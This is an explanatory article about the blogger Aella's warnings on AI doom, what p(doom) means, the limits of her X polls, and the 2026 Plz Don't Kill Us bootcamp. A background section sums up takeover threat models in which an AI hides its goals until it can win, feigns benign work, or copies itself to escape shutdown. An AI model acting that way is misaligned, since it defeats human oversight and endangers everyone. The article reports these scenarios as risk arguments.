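# Aella on AI doom: public statements, audience polls and the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp

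## Who is Aella, and what is the link to people who worry about AI?

Aella is the pen name of an American blogger and survey researcher, born in 1991 or 1992, who writes the newsletter Knowingless and posts on X as @Aella_Girl. Most of her work is about sex and psychology. She also belongs to the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, centered on the web forum LessWrong and Berkeley, California. Many of them think that advanced AI could kill everyone. Aella has also warned of this, first in a 2022 essay and then through Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp for online creators that she co-founded in 2026.

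Her audience is large for a writer with no institution behind her. On September 23, 2026, her Substack newsletter, Knowingless, had more than 146,000 subscribers, and her X account had about 255,600 followers. The encyclopedia entry *Aella (writer)* gives 124,900 subscribers and 243,200 followers for July 11, 2025, so the newsletter grew by about 17% in fourteen months and the X account by about 5%. The X account had 35,000 followers in September 2019. Aella puts her total across all platforms at around a million in *You don't need a perfectly random sample for useful data, jfc*. That figure probably counts many people more than once.

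### From webcams to surveys

Aella worked in a factory for $10 an hour before turning to sex work on MyFreeCams, a site where viewers pay performers who stream live. The site ranked performers by their average hourly earnings over the previous 60 days. In Know Your Meme's *Aella discusses her viral history, showering habits, LSD gnome posting*, she recalls being one of very few women on the site who advertised elsewhere. In March 2020 she joined the subscription site OnlyFans, where she made over $100,000 in some months.

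Aella's research grew out of her business. She surveyed almost 400 other women on OnlyFans about their incomes and looked for what correlated with higher earnings, and GQ reported on the results in February 2021. She went on to run bigger surveys, most notably one on sexual interests that had reached 970,000 people when she released an anonymized sample in *Here's my Big Kink Survey dataset, raw*. By November 2024 most of her income came from Substack. In *How To Paywall*, Aella (2025) reports that a single post turned about 6,200 readers into paying subscribers, and says she learned how to do this from the fierce competition in online sex work.

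Journalists have described Aella in different ways. GQ called her a "data-driven former tech worker", and Reason magazine called her a "data scientist". *Freelance Kinkology (with Aella)*, a 2022 podcast episode, called her a "Twitter pollster and freelance social scientist". In The Atlantic in 2025, Helen Lewis compared her to the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey. The psychologist J. Michael Bailey thought her approach was too casual but her work was worthwhile. Aella calls herself a "data hobbyist". She considers herself very good at designing surveys but less familiar with statistics than most professionals.

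These profiles describe Aella's surveys, essays and following, but mention no technical work on AI. In *How To Paywall*, she says of her writing in general that she can't compete with specialists on authority, and instead competes by drawing connections between unrelated fields and unusual experiences. Her view that AI is likely to be catastrophic adds little to the evidence about AI, because she is a popular writer passing on and judging an argument that other people developed. It may matter a fair amount for who hears the argument, since few of the people who developed it have an audience like hers.

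### How Aella came to LessWrong

In November 2021, the London podcaster Yeoh asked Aella how she had fallen into rationalist thinking (*Aella transcript*). She said someone she knew kept sending her LessWrong articles, and she kept putting them off. When she finally started reading, she followed the links from each article to others, and "it was no going back from there." In her 2022 essay on AI risk, she says she joined the community in 2015.

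Aella told Yeoh that she was attracted to rationalists' ability to question something without their moral reaction getting in the way. She didn't mention AI in that answer. She defined rationality as trying to minimize bias and make predictions. As an example of how rationalists talk, she recalled asking one early on whether they were a feminist, wanting to know if she had found an ally. The rationalist replied that they didn't know what she meant by the word, but that if she named a concrete position, they would tell her whether they supported it.

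She told Yeoh that she supports the neighbouring movement of effective altruism but finds its members a little too uptight to count herself as one. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them also worry about AI. By contrast, she said in 2019 that she felt like an extrovert for the first time among the rationalists, and that she didn't talk very much to people outside her bubble. This is relevant to weighing her views on AI, because the belief that AI may kill everyone is quite ordinary inside that bubble. Citarella's later podcast episode with her, *Doomscroll 26*, mentions her membership of LessWrong in its introduction and covers the emergence of AI.

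### Why rationalists worry about AI

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, set out to build a community of people alert to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work. According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post, he succeeded. He did it largely through essays about how to think. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, the Sequences, and in 2009 he created LessWrong. *Rationalist community*, an encyclopedia article, adds that his Harry Potter fan fiction, published from 2010 to 2015, led more people to the site. Many readers probably came for the advice on thinking and found the argument about AI there.

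The community's hopes also give it a reason to care about AI. The essay *Varieties of doom* describes LessWrong as driven by the old quest to defeat death. People who hope that technology will give them very long lives have a lot to gain or lose from AI. Similarly, Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* says many AI researchers believe that humanity can survive in the long run only with the help of superintelligent AI, provided that someone first works out how to give it human values, a problem usually called alignment.

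Over time the community developed its own institutions, mostly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed researchers from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. These institutions include Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that serves as the rationalists' conference centre and clubhouse, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. MIRI is also Aella's most concrete tie to organized AI safety, because it paid for part of the bootcamp, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*.

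MIRI argues, roughly, that AI companies train their systems until the behaviour looks right, rather than writing out the systems' goals by hand, and that nobody can reliably check what goals the training has produced. The companies intend to continue until their systems outthink people at everything, and such systems could speed up the work on their own successors. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so one whose goals differed from ours would have reason to take control. It would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win, so humanity might not get a second attempt. People could then die because they were in the way, or as a side effect, as ants die when someone paves over an anthill. Yudkowsky's summary, quoted in the podcast *The Last Invention*, is "if anyone builds it, everyone dies." MIRI concludes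 that nobody should build such systems.

Goedecke lists the ways people have suggested over two decades that an AI could kill everyone. He thinks an engineered plague is the most plausible, followed by an AI setting off a nuclear war, with robot armies and self-replicating nanomachines further down. To the objection that someone would just turn the machine off, he replies that an AI able to design such a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre. This is a decent reply, but it assumes the AI already has goals that people would want to stop it pursuing. MIRI's argument depends most on the claim that training produces such goals, and Goedecke is torn over it. The behaviour of current AI agents seems to him to support many of the early worries, but today's language models also strike him as much more human than the alien minds in the old scenarios.

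Nielsen gives a different reason to worry in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On that view, an AI that does exactly what its owner asks could still contribute to a catastrophe. Nielsen thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. People outside the rationalists' circle are worried too. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) explains why he had become worried about the future of AI after not being worried five years earlier.

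### What people mean by p(doom) and timelines

AI doom means that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of how likely that is. Goedecke traces the abbreviation to around 2010. Someone who thinks doom is likely is called a doomer, which can be a joke or an insult depending on who says it.

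A p(doom) is often imprecise, partly because people differ on which outcomes count. Goedecke explains the term as the chance that AI kills everyone, while the definition above also covers a future in which people live on under machines they can't overrule. *Varieties of doom* objects that the word "doom" groups fates milder than death with fates worse than death. Someone who puts extinction at 10% and a permanent loss of control without extinction at another 20% could honestly give their p(doom) as 10% or 30%. The distinction between AI killing 99% of people and killing everyone matters less because, as Goedecke points out, you would want the same policies in response to either threat.

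People also often leave out the year when they estimate the chance of doom, but a 20% chance by 2035 is a far more alarming forecast than a 20% chance by 2100.

The condition causes the most trouble, because some people give the chance of doom overall and others the chance of doom if someone builds superhuman AI. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the two are related like this:

P(doom) = P(someone builds it) × P(doom, if someone builds it)

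Two people can both say 20% and mean different things, even if both think there is an even chance that anyone builds superhuman AI this century. If the first means the overall risk, that implies a 40% chance of doom if it gets built (20% divided by 50%). If the second means the risk if it gets built, the overall risk is only 10%, half the first person's figure. Yudkowsky's slogan is about what happens if it gets built, so a person could accept it completely and still have a low p(doom) because they expect governments to stop the work in time.

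Some of these numbers also reflect mood more than calculation. *My AI vibes are shifting*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written in half an hour, reports a drop from about 5% to about 1% "vibewise". The post then separates the risk that AI poses to any civilisation roughly like ours from the risk to ours in particular, given where it stands now. The two could easily be very different. The rationalist who wouldn't say whether they were a feminist until Aella named something concrete would presumably want a concrete definition of "doom" too.

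Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, but people tend to leave out the level when they cite them. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post, gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community prediction for "weakly general AI" was January 2027. The post's author mostly saw AI safety people cite that date as evidence that human-level AGI was a few years off, without dwelling on the gap between the two milestones.

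Timelines and p(doom) are separate judgments, though people often hear them as one. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter had once thought it ludicrous to expect AGI by 2047, but later decided that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of progress. The commenter added that whether the community was right about the danger is a different debate. Somebody can expect human-level AI within two years and think it will go fine. Timelines do affect any p(doom) with a deadline, because if AGI arrives sooner, more of the risk falls before that date and there is less time to work on alignment first.

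## What has Aella said about the danger from AI, and what did the belief change?

Aella has warned about AI in public since 2022, but it is hard to tell how likely she thinks doom is. Press coverage, descriptions of her podcast appearances and an essay by her bootcamp co-founder give no p(doom) for her. The belief most clearly changed her work. By 2026 she had gone from writing about the danger to running a campaign about it.

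### From the 2022 essay to the nuclear comparison

Aella published *My attempts to sensemake AI risk* in Knowingless on August 9, 2022, seven years after she joined the rationalists. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly four months later, so her concern predates the chatbot boom, unlike many people's. "Sensemaking" is slang for working out what to believe about something confusing. For a writer without technical training in AI, much of that means deciding how far to trust experts who disagree with each other.

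In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (2026), Ronny Fernandez, who founded Plz Don't Kill Us with Aella, claims that both of them are unusually willing to act on their own judgment and to keep it separate from expert opinion and the prevailing wisdom. His example is finding food in a dumpster, deciding from its look, its smell and a small taste that it's fine, and eating it without shame. He concedes that this way of thinking sometimes goes wrong.

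The method is better suited to judging food than AI doom, because someone who misjudges a sandwich finds out within a day or so, while someone forecasting extinction gets almost no feedback before it's too late to use it. Outsiders also can't easily tell how independent Aella's judgment is here, because many of her friends share her conclusion.

For years, interviewers mostly wanted to talk to Aella about subjects other than AI. The physicist Steve Hsu introduced her on his podcast Manifold as a sex worker, sex researcher and data scientist, and said he had invited her because of her unusual life experiences and her interest in human sexuality. AI came up on Doomscroll, along with robot girlfriends and libertarian transhumanism. Citarella's newsletter lists that interview in two parts under July 1, 2025, but his description doesn't include her view of the danger or any forecast.

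In an interview that The San Francisco Standard published on April 22, 2026, as she was launching the bootcamp, Aella compared AI to nuclear bombs and said it would potentially be "world-altering". The comparison describes how big the effects could be but doesn't show how likely she thinks doom is. Nuclear weapons have altered the world since 1945 without ending it, so someone with a p(doom) of 5% could make the same comparison as someone at 80%.

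The comparison with nuclear weapons also fits Nielsen's worry, which is about the power superintelligence would confer, better than it fits MIRI's. A bomb has no goals and stays where its owner puts it, unlike the systems MIRI fears.

The comparison helps her most on regulation. Even most people who want the government to leave companies alone don't think a private company should be free to build nuclear bombs. Aella has told Reason magazine that her politics lean libertarian and that she likes capitalism. Transformer's reporter describes both founders of the bootcamp as libertarian capitalists who generally oppose telling the government what to do, but make an exception for regulating AI development. If that's right, the belief has changed her position on at least one political question. It probably did her little social harm, since many rationalists make the same exception.

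### How confident is she?

Aella may well have posted a number on X at some point, but old posts there are hard to find.

Aella's estimate of the danger, and her confidence in it, can't be inferred from the views of people around her. Fernandez writes that a "good chance" of AI destroying everything he cares about has been part of his worldview since about 2011, but he also describes himself and Aella as deeply different in several ways. MIRI's funding of the bootcamp doesn't establish how sure she is either. She could agree with MIRI that the danger deserves far more attention while being much less sure than Yudkowsky that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

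A p(doom) figure might tell us less than people expect. *Varieties of doom* reports that its author sometimes gave a figure of 12% in private, but felt that it didn't match any specific belief. The author also recalls that people at some point began calling anyone with a p(doom) above 10% a "doomer", on the theory that such a person has more than enough reason to act on AI. The author rejects that theory. The convention gives the same label to someone at 12%, who expects things to turn out fine, and someone at 95%, who expects almost everyone they know to die.

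There is no sign that Aella has reversed her view since 2022. But Fernandez says that he and Aella would almost certainly start campaigning for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, if they became convinced that society had grown too cautious about it. He also trusts her to stop the bootcamp if she concludes that it's making the public less sane.

This is a friend's prediction about a situation that hasn't come up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who takes the risk very seriously, gives a reason to doubt such predictions in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He warns people against giving up normal life over AI, partly because a mistake gets harder to admit as the consequences of admitting it get worse. The same is true for anyone who has founded a campaign. Aella would have to tell her funders, fellow organizers and the creators she recruited that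 she had been wrong.

### What the belief changed

Describing why she started campaigning, Aella told The San Francisco Standard that she had watched "nerds" try to explain AI risk a couple of times in 2025, and that "they don't know how to talk or get the concepts across" (quoted in Transformer). She seems to have thought that the argument was good enough but badly delivered, and that someone with her skills could get it to more people.

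As Fernandez understands it, Aella was consulting for a more conventional organization that communicates about AI risk, and saw its taste and presentation while it prepared a project. He says she came away feeling that everyone else in the field was doing it stupidly, which he considers a classic sign that you have an advantage at something and should start doing it. His account fits well with the earlier one, which is in Aella's own words.

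Fernandez argues for the campaign on the grounds that companies are racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence, that everyone alive bears the risk, and that it's better for more people to know this. Aella presumably agrees with most of this, but he doesn't attribute the argument to her.

Her work changed slowly and only in part. In October 2025, more than three years after the essay, she helped run a three-day conference on flirting and relationships, and her survey on sexual interests was still open.

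Almost nothing is on record about whether the belief changed Aella's saving, long-term plans or day-to-day mood. Neither Transformer nor Fernandez mentions such a change, so it would be a guess to say that she lives in dread or has stopped saving.

Other people who expect advanced AI soon have said more about how the belief changed their lives. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person says they still save for retirement but spend more freely on quality of life and throw more parties with loved ones. They have also changed careers to work on AI, and they donate only to efforts to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

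Mowshowitz would probably approve of the modest part. He advises keeping a life that works if the world carries on as normal. He thinks people who fail to do this lose their ability to relate to others and may also put off those who judge them professionally. He adds that burnout and existential angst don't help. Aella also has her audience to consider, because her usefulness to the cause depends on people who mostly came for something else.

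### Can someone expect doom and still pay into a pension?

Doomers who take ordinary jobs, save for old age and organize conferences on flirting may still mean what they say, because somebody with a p(doom) of 50% has to plan for the other 50% as well. A common objection is that these people don't act as if they expect to die. That would be a good argument against somebody who claimed to be certain that the world would end in five years, but it's much weaker against somebody who thinks the odds are even.

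Suppose a woman has $90,000 to divide between now and her retirement, and ignore interest. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she already has twice as many to spend. If she's sure to reach retirement, she should split the money evenly, with $45,000 for each period. If she thinks there is a probability p that doom comes first, the best amount to save is:

Savings = $90,000 × (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

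At a p of 50%, she should save $30,000 and spend $60,000 now. She would then have half as much to spend in retirement as she has today, so an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her then, which exactly makes up for the even chance that she never gets to spend it. Her savings would be a third lower than with no chance of doom, but would still look quite ordinary. She should save about $8,200 even at 90%, and the right amount falls to zero only at 100%.

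The p in this sum is the chance of doom before she retires, which may be much lower than her p(doom). Say she is 35, retires in about 30 years, and puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of doom before she retires is only about 25%, and she should save nearly $39,000. Many doomers think most of the risk comes in the next decade or two, which would bring the figure back towards $30,000.

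A better objection to saving is that the future may not be normal even without doom. If AI goes very well, it could make everyone so rich that a pension hardly matters. Suppose she gives that a 25% chance, doom 50%, and a fairly ordinary future the remaining 25%. Her savings would matter only in the last case, and the sum comes to $18,000. But AI might also take her job without killing her or making her rich, and then she would badly want savings, perhaps long before she retires. The sums seem to me more sensitive to these middling futures than to p(doom) itself.

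The title of another forum post, *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, suggests that some worried people do skip their pensions. One commenter there replied that saving in a US retirement account usually still makes sense, because you'll want the money if the world carries on roughly as it is. The commenter gave the example of a Roth 401(k), an employer's retirement plan that people pay into from taxed income, and said the money is easier to withdraw than it sounds. A commenter in the discussion of shorter timelines suggested that a Roth account beats an ordinary taxable one even for somebody certain that the world will end by 2030. You pay the same tax on the money before you put it in, and you can take out what you paid in if you need it.

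Someone who borrows heavily because they expect doom escapes the debt only if the world ends before it is due. A loan at 7% interest roughly doubles in ten years if you pay nothing back. If you borrow $10,000 and give doom a 50% chance within the decade, you have a 50% chance of owing about $20,000, so on average the loan only breaks even. Mowshowitz thinks that debt and early spending can help a little, but that the benefits shrink fast. He adds that even the most extreme timelines he has seen are long enough for people to face the consequences.

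Saving is therefore a poor test of whether somebody believes in AI doom. Spending time or money trying to prevent it is better evidence. Aella does this, though the campaign also brings her attention and standing among her friends. Her campaigning is also consistent with a low p(doom). Even a 1% chance would be enough reason to run a bootcamp, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

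## What have Aella's polls on AI asked, and what can they show?

Aella often polls her followers, but it's hard to find any of her polls on AI. None on extinction, p(doom) or timelines has turned up with its wording, options, date and result. She has probably asked about AI, but she appears to have once limited her account to followers, which would hide her polls from everyone else, and it's unclear whether that restriction still applies. Any figure for what her followers think about AI is hard to trust without the poll's question and date.

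### How Aella polls

An X poll offers up to four answers and closes within a week. The person who posts it can't see how old the voters are or where they live. Aella treats these polls as "loose, top-level broad strokes" that help her find subjects worth studying properly. She often repeats a poll later, or rewords it to see whether the answers change. She has also set her followers maths problems, from extremely easy to slightly hard, to learn which kinds of question they are likely to troll on.

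Rationalists use the term "Lizardman's Constant" for the few percent of people who give absurd answers to any survey, after a poll in which about 4% of Americans said lizard people control society. Aella says the share varies. Trolls would matter in a poll on AI doom if few people sincerely chose an answer, but they would hardly affect a result of 60%. For example, if 4% of voters picked "over 95%" for fun, she couldn't tell whether 1% or 5% of her followers meant it.

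She also led a live polling session at Manifest 2023, a Berkeley conference about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That audience was probably even less typical than her followers, since people who travel to a forecasting conference are likely to have thought about AI more than most.

Her sex survey is much more serious. More than 700,000 people had answered it by February 2025, according to The Atlantic. It took about 40 minutes, and Aella offered a "freakiness" score to people who finished. The respondents were disproportionately white, college-educated and liberal. J. Michael Bailey, the psychologist who thought her approach too casual, also praised her willingness to take on controversy. His complaint seems to fit the X polls better than this survey, whose data other people can check. But the survey is about sex, so it can't provide the missing data on AI.

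### Who follows and who votes

Selection bias occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from the people it is meant to describe. It can enter a poll on X at two points, because an account's followers differ from the public and the people who vote in the poll differ from the followers as a whole.

Here is an invented example. Suppose 20% of the public think AI doom is likely, but 60% of Aella's followers do, perhaps because she warns about it and many rationalists follow her. Suppose also that the followers who think doom likely vote twice as often as the rest, say 2% of them against 1%. Out of every 10,000 followers, 6,000 think doom likely and cast 120 votes, while the other 4,000 cast 40. The poll shows 120 out of 160, or 75%. In general:

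Poll result = (F × R) ÷ (F × R + 1 − F)

F is the share of followers who think doom is likely, and R is the rate at which they vote in the poll divided by the rate for other followers. The share who think doom is likely is 55 points higher in the poll than among the public. Of that gap, 40 points come from who chooses to follow Aella and 15 from which followers choose to vote.

More votes wouldn't correct the sample's bias. The random error would fall from about 3 points either way with 1,000 votes to about 0.3 points with 100,000, but the poll would still show 75%. People would then be more confident in a wrong answer, a problem the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls the "big data paradox."

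You also can't infer from the 75% what share of followers think doom likely. It could be 75%, if everyone votes equally often, or only 43%, if those who think doom likely vote four times as often as the rest.

Most followers don't vote in polls. When one X user with about 124,000 followers asked how likely a strong, organized backlash against AI was in the next 20 years, 1,203 people voted, or about 1%. At that rate, a poll by Aella, who has about 250,000 followers, would get around 2,500 votes.

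Elon Musk, who owns X, polled his followers on the 2024 presidential election. According to *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, his result was about 20 to 25 points away from the consensus of other polls, which had the race nearly even. Musk called his poll "super unscientific".

The wording of a question can also put people off answering. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 replied. Half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the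 same, the survey overstated how worried the field was. Aella's followers know her views on AI, so some sceptics might likewise skip a poll about doom, though others might vote just to annoy her.

Researchers can sometimes correct for this sort of bias. Scarano and colleagues found that election polls on Twitter (now X) leaned strongly towards Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020, while traditional surveys favoured the Democrats. They estimated support within each demographic group, then weighted the groups to match the electorate, which reduced errors in the election estimates to as little as 1–2% (*Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, 2024).

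Doing this would be much harder for a poll on AI doom. Weighting by age and sex helps only if Aella's followers otherwise resemble other people of the same age and sex, and on AI they probably don't. Researchers would want to adjust for things like how much of LessWrong someone has read, which no census measures. They can also check a corrected election poll against the official result, but a poll on AI doom has no such result to check against.

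Some votes may be fake. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) found gaps between the public vote counts and those shown privately to the people who posted the polls, possibly because somebody had bought votes. Few people have much reason to buy votes in a poll about AI doom, but that could change if journalists began quoting the results.

### Are the polls worth anything?

Aella responds to her critics that limited data is better than no data. In her example, you start out 50% confident that most clowns prefer pie, then hear from ten clowns, nine of whom do. She suggests this might raise your confidence to 60%.

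Aella's update to 60% confidence is small. If it were equally likely that 60% or 40% of all clowns preferred pie, finding that nine out of ten in a random sample did should make you about 96% confident that the true figure was 60%. Her smaller update already assumes that the sample is very poor. With the same caution, even a poll in which 90% of her voters expected doom should only slightly change your mind about the public's view of AI.

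Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, defends Aella by name in Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life* (2022). He points out that academic psychologists usually study undergraduates at their own universities, who aren't typical of humanity either. He thinks an unrepresentative sample is often good enough for finding out whether two things go together. But he calls selection bias "fatal for polls" meant to measure how common something is. His defence therefore doesn't cover polls used to estimate the share of people who expect AI doom. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that most of Aella's X polls measure how common something is.

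Another commenter thought Alexander was too strict about polls, arguing that an error of 10 points does little harm if you only want to know whether support for legal marijuana is nearer 20%, 50% or 80%. Someone replied that polls of psychology students can show over 40% support for a party that has 10% in the whole population. Errors that large seem quite possible when a poll's subject influences whom people follow.

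Selection can also distort the correlations that Alexander defends. A commenter gave the example of basketball. Across the whole population, taller people tend to be better at the game, but among professionals, shorter players tend to be more skilful because they needed exceptional skill to be selected.

Something similar could happen among Aella's followers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the public are interested in sex research, 20% are worried about AI, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that only people with at least one of these traits follow Aella, and that all of them are equally likely to do so. Then 20% of the followers interested in sex research would be worried about AI, but 100% of the others would be, since they'd have no other reason to follow her. A poll of her followers would show a strong link between the two that doesn't exist among the public.

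### What a poll of followers can show

An X poll is better suited to comparisons within the same audience. The textbook section *2.3.6 Nonrepresentative* explains that unrepresentative data are bad for generalizing beyond the sample but can be quite useful for comparisons within it. Aella could use a poll to learn roughly what the followers who vote think about AI, if few of them are trolling. She could then ask the same question in different words, or again a year later, and compare the answers.

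The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz once tested how much a poll's wording affected its results. He had asked his followers about their own struggles, and their answers were rosier than those of another user's followers, who were asked how stable other people seemed. Mowshowitz then asked his followers the other user's question, word for word, and got mostly the same result. The difference came mainly from the questions rather than the audiences, although some voters may have known about the dispute and tried to reproduce the other result. A cleaner test would be to show each wording to a random half of the same audience.

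Mowshowitz argues that any evidence is useful if you handle it well, and that people should run more polls on Twitter. One reader objected that strong evidence can make weak evidence almost irrelevant. I think that applies to public opinion on AI, because several proper national polls now exist and another poll of Aella's followers would add very little to them. It would still be useful for learning about her followers, whom no national poll describes.

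Aella's best example of polls showing change over time is Covid. From early 2020 she repeatedly asked followers how bad they expected it to get, and their predictions became steadily more severe every few months. She thinks worry really was rising, which is plausible because random clicking wouldn't produce a steady trend. But new followers can also produce a trend. Her X following grew about sevenfold between September 2019 and July 2025, so at least 85% of her followers in July 2025 had joined since September 2019. If polls on AI showed rising fear over those years, Aella couldn't be sure that anyone had changed their mind. The bootcamp makes this problem worse after April 2026, because a campaign about AI doom may attract followers who already fear it.

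Aella also says that most of her X polls hold up when she repeats them in full surveys elsewhere, and that her followers usually resemble respondents from other sources. But she is talking mostly about sex. Her followers are especially likely to be unusual in their views on AI, since many of them are probably rationalists.

Voters in polls on AI doom also may not answer the question as asked. In 2023 Mowshowitz asked his followers to assume that a superhuman AI was loose on the internet and wanted to kill everyone. He split its plan into ten steps, starting with getting money, and asked how likely each was to work if the earlier ones had. About a third of voters still doubted the last step, in which an AI that already controls everything it needs kills everyone.

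On the whole plan, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% didn't. The remaining voters chose to see the results without answering, and excluding them raises the AI's share to 41%. Mowshowitz noticed that multiplying the answers to the separate steps would give the AI far worse odds. He concluded that a poll like this can't get real conditional probabilities from people. Many seemed to reject the whole scenario and then said no to several steps. A poll by Aella that asked for the chance of doom "if someone builds superhuman AI" would probably have the same problem.

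### Comparing 25%, 27% and 73%

Other surveys give some idea of what people think about AI doom, but their questions differ. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in reducing threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because some people gave very high figures, including nine who said 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

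This question has a deadline and comes close to the definition of AI doom, but it covers extinction from any cause. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. The sample also leans towards worried people, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible.

Most surveys of the public don't ask for a probability. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of US adults were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of that outcome. The share is much lower when people are asked whether extinction is likely. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered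 voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

The 73% is a share of people and the 25% is the median of 59 probabilities, so together they don't show that the public is three times as worried as the experts. If everyone in a country put the chance of doom at 5% and found that alarming, they would all agree, yet a poll about concern would show 100%, a poll about whether doom is likely would show 0%, and the median probability would be 5%.

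Concern also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come, and what else people have to worry about. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and also named AI as a top issue, so most of the 6% who named AI must have had something else in mind, perhaps jobs.

To compare her followers with the summit's attendees, Aella would have to ask about the same outcome by the same year and offer probability ranges as answers. To compare her results with Quinnipiac's figure, she would have to ask how worried people are about AI, using Quinnipiac's wording.

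## What was Plz Don't Kill Us, and what did critics make of it?

Plz Don't Kill Us was a month-long bootcamp for people who make short online videos. Aella and Ronny Fernandez ran it at Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, in July 2026, and nearly 60 creators took part. One of them made a video about AI that got more than 6 million views, but it wasn't about doom, and most of the others never went viral. Critics objected to the bootcamp's funding, its taste and its message. The hardest criticism to answer came from a reporter who liked the place but watched hundreds of the videos without seeing one that argued the danger was overblown.

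### How it worked

The creators, whom the organizers called fellows, lived at Lighthaven rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who hadn't posted by 11:59 pm had to leave. The video could be about anything, according to Transformer, as long as it wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed." The bootcamp also offered a $2,000 stipend, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*, published about a month after applications opened.

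Many fellows were beginners. The others included a law student from Chile with nearly 100,000 followers for science videos in Spanish, and a woman who films herself acting out the odd verbs that the coding tool Claude Code displays while it works. A handful of rationalists and effective altruists came despite hating short videos, because they were worried enough about the danger to make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky visited, as did CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI on how it talks to the public. The musician Grimes, an advertised mentor, spoke to the fellows by video call.

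The only budget figures are second-hand, from Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post about Aella's April interview with The San Francisco Standard. According to the post, the organizers aimed to raise $800,000, had already raised about 60% of it from MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and planned for up to 100 creators. If they spent the full $800,000 on 60 fellows, that was over $13,000 each. CJ called the bootcamp "another multi-million-dollar thing", but may have been speaking loosely, since the goal was well below that.

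Most of what is known about the month itself comes from an article in Transformer, which has some connection to the AI safety movement. Its publisher runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and funds them to work in major newsrooms. The article discloses this and lists both the fellowship and Plz Don't Kill Us among the movement's attempts to inform the public.

### Why the videos didn't have to mention AI

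Aella thought that "nerds" explained the danger badly. Winsome Marketing reports that she wanted to prompt action rather than anxiety. She hoped people would call their representatives, so that politicians would understand that the public takes the threat seriously.

By the same account, she rated her own worry at nine out of ten, which is not the same as a p(doom) of 90%. She also said she wasn't saving for retirement and had "done a lot of grieving in advance." If the agency retold the interview accurately, her beliefs about AI have changed her plans and mood as well as her work.

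The organizers tried hard to convince fellows that they didn't need to post about AI. One organizer, keltan, who works for MIRI, told Transformer that the message was "No, no, do silly things!" The organizers thought creators would make better videos if they had room to be themselves, and that people would notice if a video felt like an advertisement for AI safety. Fernandez also feared running an "indoctrination camp", and thought organizers would create one by accident unless they tried very hard not to.

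Other funders have been flexible too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned about AI, has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content since it launched a digital media accelerator in 2025. Some creators who have worked with the movement post mostly about other subjects, and the videos it backs don't always cover the most dire forecasts.

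Tyler Alterman, a fellow who spent the 2010s as a professional effective altruist, gave Transformer a reason for this restraint. Asked what would happen if the singer Ariana Grande joined the bootcamp, he said it would be jarring and alienate many of her fans. He thought effective altruists often put people off by becoming a "cause robot", and said he had turned himself into one.

The organizers also hoped to end up with famous friends. Keltan said of fellows who might become big creators, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." Fernandez added that famous people attract other famous people. This plan is in tension with the wish for authentic videos. A creator's followers listen partly because they think she is saying what she believes, and they'd have less reason to listen if she posted about AI because the people who once housed her had asked her to.

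### How much accuracy is reach worth?

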